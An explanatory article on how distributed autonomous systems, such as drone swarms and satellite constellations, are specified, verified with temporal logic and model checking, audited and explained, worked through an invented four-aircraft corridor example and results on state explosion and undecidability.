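# Verifying and explaining distributed autonomous systems in military and space robotics

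## What distributed autonomous systems are and what it means to check them

A distributed autonomous system is a group of robots, aircraft or spacecraft that each sense, decide and act on their own, and coordinate by exchanging messages or observing one another. No central controller has all the information or issues the commands. Engineers call each member an agent, and a large group of usually similar agents a swarm. In *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics*, Chen and Ng (2021) describe the typical swarm robot as having low capability and few resources. The group is useful because of its emergent behaviour, which arises from the agents' interactions with each other and their surroundings and is not programmed into any single agent. Chen and Ng list mine clearance and surveillance among the military uses.

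Before such a group operates over a battlefield or in orbit, someone has to judge whether it will work as intended. This is harder than judging one machine, mostly because every agent can follow its own program exactly while the group does something nobody wanted.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

Robotics papers use "centralised", "decentralised" and "distributed" loosely, so it is safer to ask who makes a particular decision, what information it is based on, and who can overrule it.

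Under centralised control, one controller collects reports from all the agents, uses this view of the whole group to decide what each should do, and sends the commands. The controller can be a base station or a robot with a powerful onboard computer, as *A Survey on Passing-through Control of Multi-Robot Systems in Cluttered Environments* (2023) points out. The agents don't make these decisions themselves, so the controller rarely has to overrule them.

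*Dieu khien he da tac tu* (2026), a Vietnamese text on multi-agent control, defines decentralised control as control shared between local controllers and a central one. Each agent's local controller handles the low-level work, while the central controller gathers some information about all the agents and sends each one high-level commands. Industrial robots often work this way. Each robot controls its own position and force, and the central controller schedules the stages of the job. The central controller can overrule an agent, though it may have only part of the agent's information.

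Under fully distributed control, each agent computes its own action from its own measurements and the messages it receives, and no agent has authority over the rest. A human outside the group may still have some authority if there is a radio link. Chen and Ng grade that link from no contact after deployment, through one-way communication in either direction, to two-way communication. If a swarm can send messages to its commander but cannot receive them, the commander can monitor the mission but cannot stop it.

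Other writers define these terms differently. In *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call a system "decentralised" whenever its robots make their own decisions from local information. They warn that specialists in networked control often use the word only for agents that do not communicate at all, and call agents that do communicate "distributed". *Coordinated Multi-Robot Trajectory Tracking Control over Sampled Communication* (2021) uses the specialists' definition. Its "decentralised" robots each track a pre-planned path using only their own position, which makes them vulnerable when a disturbance or a failed robot upsets the plan. "Decentralised" can therefore mean that the centre can overrule the robots or that the robots do not communicate, depending on the document.

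Autonomy is separate from distribution. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft, to describe how much autonomy technology a spacecraft carries, and extends the idea to constellations and swarms. A single rover could score high on such a scale without being part of a distributed system.

### Why designers give up the centre

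Scale is the best-quantified reason to distribute control. *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (Fielding, Demazure and colleagues, 2026) argues that control from the ground does not scale to tens or hundreds of satellites, because the load on operators and ground stations grows with the fleet. The team, led from the French space agency CNES, emulated a constellation of 66 satellites and sent it one update to a catalogue of orbiting objects. The ground station sent 66 messages when it contacted every satellite directly, but only one when the satellites passed the update among themselves. The satellites then needed 65 messages if they forwarded the update along a tree of links, or 177 if each one forwarded it to all its neighbours. Total traffic therefore did not fall, but the ground station's share did, which matters more for scaling. The emulated links lost only 0.001%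 of messages and the network never changed shape, so the result supports distribution as a way to reduce the load on the ground but is little evidence of how well it copes with bad conditions.

Delay is another reason to make decisions locally. A ground station has to wait for a satellite to come into view, and a radio signal to Mars takes minutes each way, which is too long for a vehicle that needs to avoid a collision. An enemy can also jam radio links by deliberately transmitting noise. A drone that needs instructions from a centre then can't continue, whereas one that decides locally can, though with less information because jamming also cuts it off from its neighbours.

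Designers also expect to lose units. According to *A Survey on Passing-through Control of Multi-Robot Systems in Cluttered Environments*, a fault in the central node of a centralised system causes the entire system to fail. A swarm has no such single point of failure, and Chen and Ng add that losing a few robots matters little when many are collecting the same data. However, distributed control is much harder to implement. The survey says that centralised schemes usually provide good control, and Karam and colleagues note that robots deciding separately must still reach compatible decisions.

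### Two local decisions

Traditionally, trackers such as the US Space Force warn operators when their satellites are at risk of colliding, and the operators then arrange a manoeuvre between themselves, often by email, according to the Hoover Institution. Each of SpaceX's Starlink satellites instead carries an onboard avoidance system, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022). In a July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gave its threshold for a manoeuvre as a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, compared with the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. Its satellites made 207,152 propulsive manoeuvres in six months.

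The satellite decides, but it relies largely on outside information. According to eoPortal, the satellites work from tracking data sent up from the ground. That data is only as good as what other operators share. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause* relays SpaceX's account of a case from August 2026. Another operator's satellite manoeuvred without notice, and the updated warning reached the Starlink satellite 30 minutes before the closest approach, too late for it to fire its thrusters. It turned edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two passed 134 metres apart. SpaceX blames the other operator, whose version the account does not include.

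People disagree about who should be able to overrule such a decision. SpaceX sees human approval as a hazard in itself. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system* quotes the company as saying that one late avoidance manoeuvre might have failed if a person had needed to approve it. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, agrees that a person cannot approve every small correction, but objects to letting a probability threshold authorise a manoeuvre by itself. He wants operators to separate the evidence (how likely a collision is) from the decision (which response is best) and from the authority to act, including who holds a veto. He also worries that one fleet's manoeuvre can invalidate another fleet's forecast and prompt a second manoeuvre. He gives no example of such a chain and says it is not inevitable, but the worry is reasonable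 because it could happen even if every satellite did exactly what its operator intended.

A military drone can face a similar choice. Suppose several drones are each searching an area, and one stops receiving messages from its neighbour. Under a rule that looks sensible, it drops its own search and takes over the neighbour's. But the messages could have stopped because the enemy shot the neighbour down, or only because jamming blocked them. Two other drones may follow the same rule, leaving three areas unwatched while all three drones search one. If the jamming also blocks the commander's link, the commander can't correct them.

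### Five kinds of checking

People say "check" for at least five different jobs, and a system can pass one while failing the next.

Verification checks whether a system, or a model of it, meets its stated specification. For the satellite, an engineer would verify that the software commands a manoeuvre every time the computed probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. Ordinary testing covers some of this. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots in safety-critical roles, and advocate formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software.

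In validation the engineer asks whether the specification and the system fit the real need and the real environment. The software might obey its threshold perfectly while the probability it computes is worthless. This is no idle concern: SpaceX complains in its July report that some operators publish predicted paths that are physically implausible, including suborbital ones for satellites in stable circular orbits. (Some workplaces treat "verification" and "validation" as synonyms, which hides exactly this kind of failure.)

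Assurance means determining whether a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and justifying that judgment. The developer usually writes an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and a regulator or commander judges it. Verification results are only part of the evidence.

An auditor works afterwards from records to establish what the system did, why, and which agents contributed. For the 134-metre pass, that means finding out when the other satellite moved, when the warning arrived and what the Starlink satellite could still have done.

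Finally, explaining a system means telling a particular person why it did something, in terms that person can use. A commander who wants to know why a drone left its area gains little from a forty-thousand-line log, even if the log is complete and would satisfy an auditor.

### The corridor example

In an invented example, four aircraft, A, B, C and D, must each fly once through a corridor that may hold at most two at a time. There is no controller. At any moment, each aircraft is waiting, inside, or through. It sends the other three the message "inside" when it enters and "out" when it leaves. Each aircraft keeps one entry for each of the others, showing the message with the latest time stamp it has received from that aircraft. All entries start as "not inside". A waiting aircraft enters if its entries show fewer than two aircraft inside. Messages may arrive late or never.

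A *state* is a complete description of the system at one instant. Here it consists of the status of all four aircraft, the contents of their four records, and any messages still in the air. The statuses allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations and the twelve yes-or-no entries in the records allow 2¹² = 4,096, which makes 331,776 combinations before anyone counts a message in flight, though many of them can never occur. A *transition* is a single event that turns one state into the next: an aircraft enters or leaves, or a message arrives or disappears. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins at the start and proceeds by transitions. One run goes like this:

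1. All four aircraft are waiting, and every record shows nobody inside.
2. A enters. Its message reaches B, C and D.
3. B's record shows one aircraft inside, so B enters and sends its own message.
4. B's message has not yet reached C. C's record still shows only A inside, so C enters.

Three aircraft are now in a corridor for two because C made its decision before B's message arrived. All three obeyed the rule, and the network lost no messages.

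To state what went wrong precisely, engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Luckcuck and colleagues list many studies that use the variety called linear temporal logic, on pilotless aircraft and autonomous satellites among other things. Two of its operators are enough here. G p ("always p") holds at a point in a run if p is true there and in every later state. F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true there or in some later state. Let n be the number of aircraft inside. The safety requirement, "always, at most two inside", is then

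G (n ≤ 2)

and the progress requirement, "every waiting aircraft eventually enters", is, for each aircraft i,

G (waitingᵢ → F insideᵢ)

where the arrow means "if … then". The system satisfies a requirement only if every possible run does, so the four steps above are enough to show that the rule fails on safety. Note also that n is a global property in the making: it is a fact about the group, and no aircraft has it on board. Each has only a record from which to guess it.

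A finite part of a run is enough to show that a system has violated a safety requirement, because once a third aircraft is inside, nothing later can undo the violation. The progress requirement cannot be refuted this way, since an aircraft that has waited for an hour might still enter in the next minute. Practical specifications therefore often add a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", so that an observer can detect when the system misses it.

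Safety and progress are both required because either is trivial to satisfy alone. Aircraft could satisfy safety by never entering, and progress by always entering regardless of other aircraft.

The corridor rule can also fail on progress, but only if messages are lost. Suppose A and B enter and leave, and both of their "out" messages to D are lost. C also crosses. D's record shows two aircraft inside forever, so D waits forever beside an empty corridor. Delayed messages are enough to break the safety requirement, but they cannot cause this failure on their own. If every message eventually arrives, every aircraft inside eventually leaves, and an aircraft whose record keeps permitting entry eventually enters, then D's record must at some point show the corridor clear, and D enters.

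Better record-keeping would not fix the rule. The satellites of Fielding and colleagues keep their catalogue much as the aircraft keep their records, with the latest time stamp winning. The design guarantees that any two satellites that have received the same updates hold the same data, but not that they have received the same updates yet, and C went wrong because of such a delay. A stricter rule could prevent this, such as requiring each aircraft to get permission from all three others before entering, but then one aircraft with a dead radio can keep all the others waiting. Fielding and colleagues describe this as a choice between consistency and availability, which a designer has to make whenever the network can split into parts that cannot reach each other. They chose availability, which is fine for a catalogue that can be a little out of date but not for a corridor with a hard limit of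 two.

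## Why distribution makes checking harder

In the corridor example, B and C each read "one inside" and both entered, which put three aircraft in a corridor for two. An engineer who tested the aircraft one at a time would find nothing wrong. She could put C on a bench, feed it every possible sequence of messages, and confirm that it never enters when its record shows two inside. The other three would pass as well. Write rᵢ for the number of other aircraft that aircraft i's record shows inside. She has then verified, for each aircraft,

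G (enterᵢ → rᵢ < 2)

but the requirement on the group is G (n ≤ 2), where n is the number actually inside. To get from one to the other she needs an extra premise: whenever an aircraft enters, its record shows at least as many aircraft as are really there. Then rᵢ < 2 would mean at most one aircraft inside, and the new arrival would make two. No aircraft's program can guarantee that premise, because its truth depends on how fast the network delivers messages. The size of the failure has no fixed limit either. If every message is slow at the start, all the records show an empty corridor and all four aircraft fly in. With twenty aircraft, all twenty do.

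A central controller, the dispatcher, can enforce the corridor's limit of two aircraft by issuing permits. It issues a permit only when fewer than two are outstanding, and cancels one only when its holder reports that it has left. Aircraft enter only with a permit. Every aircraft inside therefore holds an outstanding permit, so there can never be more than two inside. This is a complete safety proof, and it holds even if messages are late or lost. It doesn't guarantee progress, because losing an aircraft's report that it has left can leave a place unused forever. The proof is short because one computer holds the count of outstanding permits and only that computer can change it.

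The gap between the program and the requirement is even wider in swarms. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, point out that developers program the individual robots but want a particular behaviour from the whole swarm. Developers often work by trial and error, adjusting the individual rules until the group does roughly what they hoped. This may produce a swarm that works, but the engineer still has to find an argument for why it works.

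### Counting the states

Model checking can examine the whole group at once. A program searches every state the group can reach for one that breaks the requirement, but the large number of states makes this search difficult.

A slightly more realistic corridor model gives each aircraft five local states: waiting, approaching, inside, leaving and through. Four aircraft then have 5⁴ = 625 combinations of states, which a laptop can search instantly. Twenty aircraft have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Each extra aircraft multiplies the total by five, and engineers call this growth state explosion.

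Messages greatly increase the number of states to check. Suppose each aircraft announces its new state to each of the others over a direct one-way link, and a link is either empty or holds one of five messages. Four aircraft need twelve links, which have 6¹² combinations of contents. Multiplying by the 625 combinations of aircraft states gives about 1.4 × 10¹² states. If the same aircraft communicate only with a dispatcher, they need eight links, four in each direction, and the total is about 10⁹, not counting the dispatcher's own state.

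| | Direct links | Links to and from a dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Links, 4 aircraft | 12 | 8 |
| States, 4 aircraft | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Links, 20 aircraft | 380 | 40 |
| States, 20 aircraft | 5 × 10³⁰⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |

The gap widens because n aircraft need n(n − 1) direct links but only 2n links to a centre.

The comparison should also include the dispatcher's memory. If the dispatcher stores the last reported state of each of the four aircraft, its total rises by a factor of 625 to about 6.6 × 10¹¹. But without a dispatcher, each aircraft has to store the same information about the three others. These twelve records raise the total for direct links to about 3.3 × 10²⁰, so including memory in both totals makes the comparison worse for the distributed version.

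These totals largely determine how long checking takes. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives a model-checking algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the specification and the size of the graph of global states and transitions. An exhaustive search can hardly do better, so the difficulty is the size of the graph. At an assumed million states a second, 10⁹ states take about 17 minutes and 1.4 × 10¹² take 16 days, while 10³⁰⁹ are too many for any computer to list.

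The figures are upper bounds, because many of the combinations can never occur and a checker only has to visit those that can. Real swarms also have fewer links than this one. If twenty aircraft each send messages to four neighbours, there are 80 links rather than 380. But the model omits positions, speeds, fuel, wind and any enemy, all of which would add states. Farrell and colleagues attribute the state explosion in swarm models to the changing environment as well as the number of interacting robots. The dispatcher reduces the twenty-aircraft case from 10³⁰⁹ states to 10⁴⁵, which is still far too many to enumerate. The permit argument above can handle this case because it works for any number of aircraft and needs no enumeration.

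### Checking every group size

A manufacturer might want to know that a rule is safe for any number of aircraft, so that nobody has to repeat the analysis when the customer buys more. For each fixed number, the state space is finite and conventional model checking applies, as *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (2021) explains, but this can't prove that the system is correct at every size. For example, checking groups of four to twenty aircraft doesn't show that the rule is safe for twenty-one.

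In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that checking a requirement for every group size is undecidable in general. This means that no algorithm can take any program for the agents and any requirement, always finish, and always answer correctly whether groups of every size satisfy the requirement.

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof that no general algorithm can check whether a distributed system is safe for every possible number of agents. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that work on an endless tape of cells. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will eventually reach its final state. A line of agents can simulate a Turing machine if each agent simulates one cell and passes control to its left or right neighbour by message. Each agent needs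 only a small, finite program. If the machine reaches its final state, it uses a finite number of cells to do so, and a group of that many agents will reach that state too. If the machine never reaches it, no group will. If the final state is labelled "unsafe", an algorithm that could check all group sizes could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

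The construction depends on agents knowing who their neighbours are, and the results differ for anonymous agents. Esparza describes identical, anonymous agents that broadcast messages which everyone receives at the same instant. An algorithm can decide whether such agents could reach an unsafe state at any group size, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a family that includes exponentials and towers of exponentials. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, report that for the same kind of broadcast, requirements that something keeps happening are undecidable. If the agents in the corridor were anonymous and used instant messages, the limit of two could therefore be checked, but there may be no general method for checking that no agent waits forever.

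Recent results put the boundary in much the same place. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2026) studies any number of identical programs that communicate through shared storage. Whether one of them can reach a given point is decidable with a reasonable amount of memory, unless the programs can generate values guaranteed to be new. If they can, the problem is undecidable, even with only two shared storage locations and two private ones per program. The proof uses the new values as identity numbers, which let the programs elect a leader and organise the rest into a chain of helpers. Real aircraft have identity numbers, and the records in the corridor example depend on them.

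The aircraft could share a counter of free places instead of exchanging messages. In *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, Roupin (2026) shows that checking safety is undecidable in general for identical processes sharing several counters, but takes little computation if there is only one counter or if no process can test whether a counter is zero. These results assume that the counters start at zero, and Roupin warns that for counters without zero tests, even a starting value of one would increase the computation needed. A corridor with two free places would naturally start its counter at two. A counter that every aircraft can read and change at once is also a small central controller, so using one partly gives up distribution.

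Apt and Kozen's theorem does not make any particular rule impossible to prove safe. The dispatcher's permit rule, for example, has a three-sentence proof that covers every group size. *Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* reports that automatic theorem provers completed an undecidable kind of check on a collection of non-trivial examples. For some kinds of communication, checking a few small groups is enough to establish whether a rule is safe in all larger ones. Someone who will only ever fly four aircraft can ignore the theorem, because their obstacle is the number of states.

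### Designing the rules

Distribution also makes synthesis much harder. In synthesis, a computer derives the agents' programs from the requirement so that they are correct from the start, which is attractive because checking a finished design is so hard.

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied the problem of finding one finite program for each processor in a distributed system so that together the programs satisfy a given temporal logic requirement whatever the environment does. The architecture, which fixes the processors and the connections between them, is also given. They proved the problem undecidable in general. An algorithm exists for a restricted class of hierarchical architectures, but its running time grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

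Later work showed that the problem is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information fork, as *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) explains. A fork exists when two processes each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. For example, B and C form a fork if each has a sensor that the other cannot read. Nearly every useful swarm has a fork, because swarms are usually built to put sensors in different places.

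Making all the agents identical makes them easier to check, but not necessarily easier to design. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that if all the processes must run the same program, the synthesis problem becomes undecidable even for some architectures without a fork.

Some other versions of the problem are easier to solve. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) uses a model in which every process can interact with the environment, and shows that synthesis is decidable when the architecture is hierarchical and each requirement concerns a single process. For one server with clients that don't communicate with each other, synthesis takes exponential time. *Adam*, a synthesis tool, reportedly also takes exponential time for any fixed number of system components facing a single source of uncertainty, provided that the goal is to avoid bad states. In the example given for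 *Adam*, two robots exchange what they know about which machines are broken before they choose. A designer who can fit a swarm into one of these special cases should do so.

A different difficulty appears when the designer wants the best behaviour rather than just acceptable behaviour. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues consider agents that act over a fixed number of steps. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action using only the observations it has had so far. What happens next and how much reward the group earns depend on all the agents' actions together and on chance. They ask whether any set of individual plans earns an expected reward of at least some target K.

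The comparison with a single decision-maker goes as follows, for problems with fewer steps than states:

| Who decides | What they see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete: solvable in a polynomial amount of memory, probably not in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents | Each its own part | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

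NEXP is the class of problems for which an idealised machine could guess an answer and confirm it in exponential time. Real machines can't guess, and if NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. Only the problem in the last row has been proved to need more than polynomial time. Almost everyone expects the same of the problem with one partially informed agent, but nobody has proved it. The problem is therefore provably harder with two partially informed agents than with one fully informed agent, but the claim that it is harder with two partially informed agents than with one rests on standard conjectures.

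More surprisingly, the difficulty remains even when the agents' combined observations reveal the complete state, with each agent holding only part of the information.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows why, using a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether a huge square board can be filled with tiles, given rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. It is known to be NEXP-complete, because a short number can describe an astronomically large board. The proof turns this problem into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random, tells each agent about one of them, and asks each to name a tile for its square. The agents lose points if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Neither knows the other's square, so the only way never to lose is to agree beforehand on a legal tiling of the entire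 board. A single controller who saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit each other, and could do so on the spot.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a proof that even approximating the best plan is as hard as finding it. They also found that letting the agents communicate did not lower the worst-case difficulty in any class of problem they examined. Independence between agents did lower it. If one agent's actions don't affect another's situation or observations, some problems with a suitable goal can be solved in polynomial time. The corridor doesn't meet this condition once the designer wants it used efficiently, because whether D should enter depends on what A, B and C have done.

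Pnueli and Rosner's result and Bernstein's both concern finding a controller, not checking one that already exists, so they don't support the claim that nobody can verify a swarm. Once somebody has written finite programs for four aircraft and fixed the capacity of the links, the combined system is an ordinary finite graph, and the distributed origin of the programs affects only the graph's size. Bernstein and colleagues use much the same fact in their proof, where they treat a group with a fixed set of plans as one agent with one plan, whose performance a computer can evaluate by standard methods.

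They affect checking indirectly. Where automatic design is infeasible, people write the rules by hand or tune them by experiment, and so rely more on checking them afterwards.

### Where the decision was

After an incident, an auditor wants to find the decision that caused it. When a dispatcher issues the permits, the auditor can check its log. If three aircraft are inside, either the log shows a permit the dispatcher should not have issued, or an aircraft entered without one.

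In the distributed version, B and C each log "one inside, entered". Every entry is accurate and every action is permitted, but no log records a decision to put three aircraft in the corridor, because no aircraft made that decision. No aircraft could have recorded the global state either, because none saw it at the time.

The auditor has to reconstruct what happened from four logs, which requires knowing the order of events. If each log has ten entries and the clocks can't be trusted, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ ways to interleave them. Matching each message received with the message sent eliminates many of these, but can still leave the order of some events unknown. If one robot crashed and its recorder burned, the three surviving logs may not be enough to show whether its message was late or was never sent.

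Distribution also makes explanation harder, for a related reason. C entered because its record showed one aircraft inside. Explaining why three aircraft were inside involves B's entry, C's entry, the delay between them and a rule that ignores delays. If any one of these had been different, there would have been only two. The logs alone aren't enough to decide which of them to blame. A commander who receives only C's reason gets a true explanation that is useless for preventing the next incident.

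### When distribution makes checking easier

This does not mean that a central controller is always easier to check. The corridor rule fails because it makes safety depend on a number that no aircraft can observe, and a designer can choose one that doesn't.

Suppose A and B may use the corridor only between 12:00 and 12:10, and C and D only between 12:20 and 12:30. If each aircraft stays within its slot, there are never more than two inside, and none of them needs to send a message. Local compliance now guarantees the global property, so the engineer can check each aircraft separately. With five states per aircraft, she checks twenty states instead of 625. If all four run the same program with only the slot changed, she can do most of the work once. Faults are also easier to isolate, because three aircraft can be inside only if at least one broke its own rule. This is the independence that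 Goldman and Zilberstein found so valuable. The drawbacks are that the corridor stands empty for ten minutes while C waits, and that the clocks must agree to within that gap.

Checking is also easier when the agents are identical. If it matters only how many aircraft are inside, not which ones, a checker can replace the list of twenty states with five counts that add up to twenty. This reduces the number of combinations from 9.5 × 10¹³ to 10,626. Farrell and colleagues note that both exploiting symmetry and counting robots in this way work only for swarms with homogeneous behaviour, so a mixed team of scouts and jammers benefits less. Damage to an aircraft also limits the reduction, because that aircraft is no longer identical to the others.

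Using symmetry also can't remove all the extra states that messages create. Treating identical aircraft as interchangeable merges at most 20! states into one, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which still leaves more than 10²⁹⁰ of the fully linked group's 5 × 10³⁰⁹ states. Counting agents works well when they react to how many others are in some state, but much less well when each keeps its own, possibly outdated, record of every other agent.

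The proof for the dispatcher assumes that it never loses its memory. If it restarts with an empty memory while two aircraft are inside, it can issue two more permits, allowing four aircraft into a corridor meant for two. If it fails completely, no more aircraft can enter, and if it is a light-minute away, every aircraft waits at least two minutes for an answer. A dispatcher that did more than count, such as one that planned routes for twenty aircraft from late and partial reports, would be a large program with many internal states and its own bugs.

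The usual way to avoid a single point of failure is to add a second dispatcher. The two must then exchange messages to agree on how many permits are outstanding, and those messages may arrive late or not at all. If the link between them fails and both keep issuing permits, the corridor's original problem returns, now between the two dispatchers instead of between B and C.

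## Proving properties of a whole swarm by model checking

The corridor rule's flaw was easy to find by hand because the example is tiny. A model checker automates the search and either finds a run that breaks the requirement or proves that the model has none.

### Checking the corridor rule

The engineer first builds a model from the states and transitions described earlier, leaving out speed, wind and fuel. She can also leave out the time stamps, because each aircraft crosses only once. The model only needs to ignore an "inside" message that arrives after an "out" message from the same aircraft.

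Next she states the property, G (n ≤ 2), and starts the search. The tool begins at the initial state, generates every state one event away, then every state two events away, and so on. It stores the states it has reached so that it never explores one twice.

| Events from the start | New states | Most aircraft inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 2 |
| 3 | search stops at a violation | 3 |

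Once aircraft A is inside, its three messages are in flight. A may then leave, or one of the messages may arrive or disappear, which makes seven possible next states. Any of the four aircraft could enter first, so this accounts for 28 of the 34 states. In the other six, a second aircraft has entered, with one state for each possible pair.

At the third level the tool finds a state that breaks the requirement and prints the run that led to it, called a counterexample. In this run A, B and C enter in turn, and all nine messages are still in flight at the end. It is shorter than the run in the first section because no message has to arrive. The engineer must then decide whether the rule or the model is wrong. If the real radio always delivered messages before anyone else could decide, this run could never happen and she would correct the model. Otherwise she changes the rule and searches again.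 The tool found the flaw after checking only 39 safe states, but to prove a corrected rule safe it must visit every state the model can reach.

A counterexample to the progress requirement must be an infinite run. In a finite model, such a run eventually repeats a state, so the tool searches for a path into a loop in which, for example, D waits throughout. In the earlier case, where lost messages leave D waiting beside an empty corridor, the loop is a single state in which nothing further happens. The engineer also adds a fairness condition, which excludes runs where an aircraft could always act but never does. Without it, the tool could report unrealistic loops in which D could enter the corridor but never gets a turn.

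### From an asteroid mission to radio contact

Some of the early work on swarms came from NASA, which was considering the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a mission to send small swarms of spacecraft to study the asteroid belt. In 2003 and 2004, Rouff and colleagues compared four ways of specifying the mission. Communicating Sequential Processes describes agents by the messages they exchange, and the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems adds weights to their choices. X-Machines are state machines with a memory, and Unity Logic is used to reason about how a program's state changes. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) reports that the NASA team found none of the four sufficient on its own.

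Winfield and colleagues proposed temporal logic instead, for both the individual robots and the swarm. Their test case was the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots in radio contact without information about their positions. A robot normally moves forward and counts the neighbours within radio range. The algorithm treats a count below a threshold α as a sign that the robot is leaving the swarm, and turns it back. When the count recovers, the robot makes a random turn so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

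The researchers specified two desirable properties: that every robot has a neighbour infinitely often, and that every robot eventually has at least k neighbours and keeps at least that many. They noticed that the second still allows the swarm to split into separate groups of k + 1 robots. Such a split would pass the check, because a model checker tests only the property it is given. *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that an automatic theorem prover could handle proofs of this kind, but slowly.

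Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), turned to model checking. They placed two or three robots on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces one of four directions, moves one square at a time and can detect others in the eight surrounding squares. On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes of motion, or 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 and three have 8 million. The team set α to 1 and checked, for each robot i,

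G F connectedᵢ

meaning that a robot may lose contact but always regains it later. The answer depended on how the model let the robots take turns:

| Timing in the model | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot may take many steps in a row, but none stops forever | Fails | Fails |
| Each moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Each moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
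| All move at the same time | Holds | Fails |

The team had expected the first option to be the most realistic because real robots share no clock, but it allows one robot to take hundreds of steps while another stands still. They settled on simultaneous movement because the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their radio contact several times per step. That reason is sensible, but the team adopted this assumption only after the other three versions had failed, and the only positive result in the table depends on it.

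The three-robot failure is more convincing. Robots 1 and 2 travel north together while robot 3, beside them, heads south. After one step robot 3 is out of range and turns around, but it is now two squares behind and moves no faster than the others. Robots 1 and 2 are still within range of each other, so neither turns back, and robot 3 follows them forever. Neither extending the radio range to two squares nor raising α to 2 prevented failures.

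This confirmed a weakness that Julien Nembrini, who studied the algorithm in his doctoral thesis, had already described. A group can break apart where a single link holds it together, and he had designed the beta algorithm to avoid this. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced the same kinds of failure in a separate simulation. They proved that, when the robots move simultaneously, a failure that doesn't depend on the grid wrapping around also occurs on every larger grid, so they didn't need to search larger grids for it.

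The property itself would be too weak for larger swarms. Four robots could split into two pairs and satisfy it forever.

### Counting agents and calculating probabilities

Some of the three-robot checks took hours, so adding robots one by one was an impractical way to verify a swarm large enough to be useful. Counting abstraction avoids this problem by recording only how many robots are in each state. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used it on 100 to 500 robots that search for food, grab it, deposit it at a nest, return without any, or rest. They combined it with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a requirement is to hold in a model whose transitions have probabilities.

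They asked PRISM, for example, for the probability that the swarm's energy never falls below its starting level between 2,000 and 10,000 seconds, and it returned 0.59. That figure covers all the swarm sizes and every probability of finding food from 0 to 1. Because fixed equations determine how many robots change state at each step, the 0.59 seems to be the share of these settings that meet the energy requirement, rather than the probability that a particular swarm will succeed.

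The equations also lose some of the randomness. If 100 searching robots each have an even chance of finding food, the model moves exactly 50 of them, while a real swarm might move 43 or 58. The model also rounds fractions to whole robots. If 20 robots each have a 1% chance, the expected number is 0.2, which rounds to zero, so none finds anything. An exact count would keep these random variations but would need more states. Either way, the model no longer records where any robot is, so it would be useless for checking radio contact.

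In the corridor a probability can be calculated by hand. Suppose A enters, and then B, C and D decide in turn before anyone leaves. Each message arrives before its receiver decides with probability p, independently of the others. B enters whatever it has heard. C stays out only if it has heard from both A and B, which has probability p². If C stays out, D also stays out with probability p². The probability that more than two aircraft end up inside is therefore

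1 − p⁴

This is 34% for p = 0.9 and still about 4% for p = 0.99. In both cases, an ordinary model checker would report only that the rule can fail.

The engineer will probably estimate p from radio trials, and her estimate will be slightly wrong. If she knows only that p lies between 0.88 and 0.92, the risk lies between 28% and 40%, and a cautious commander should use the higher figure. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem of whether a group of agents can guarantee a requirement when every transition probability may be off by up to ε and each agent sees only part of the system and has limited memory.

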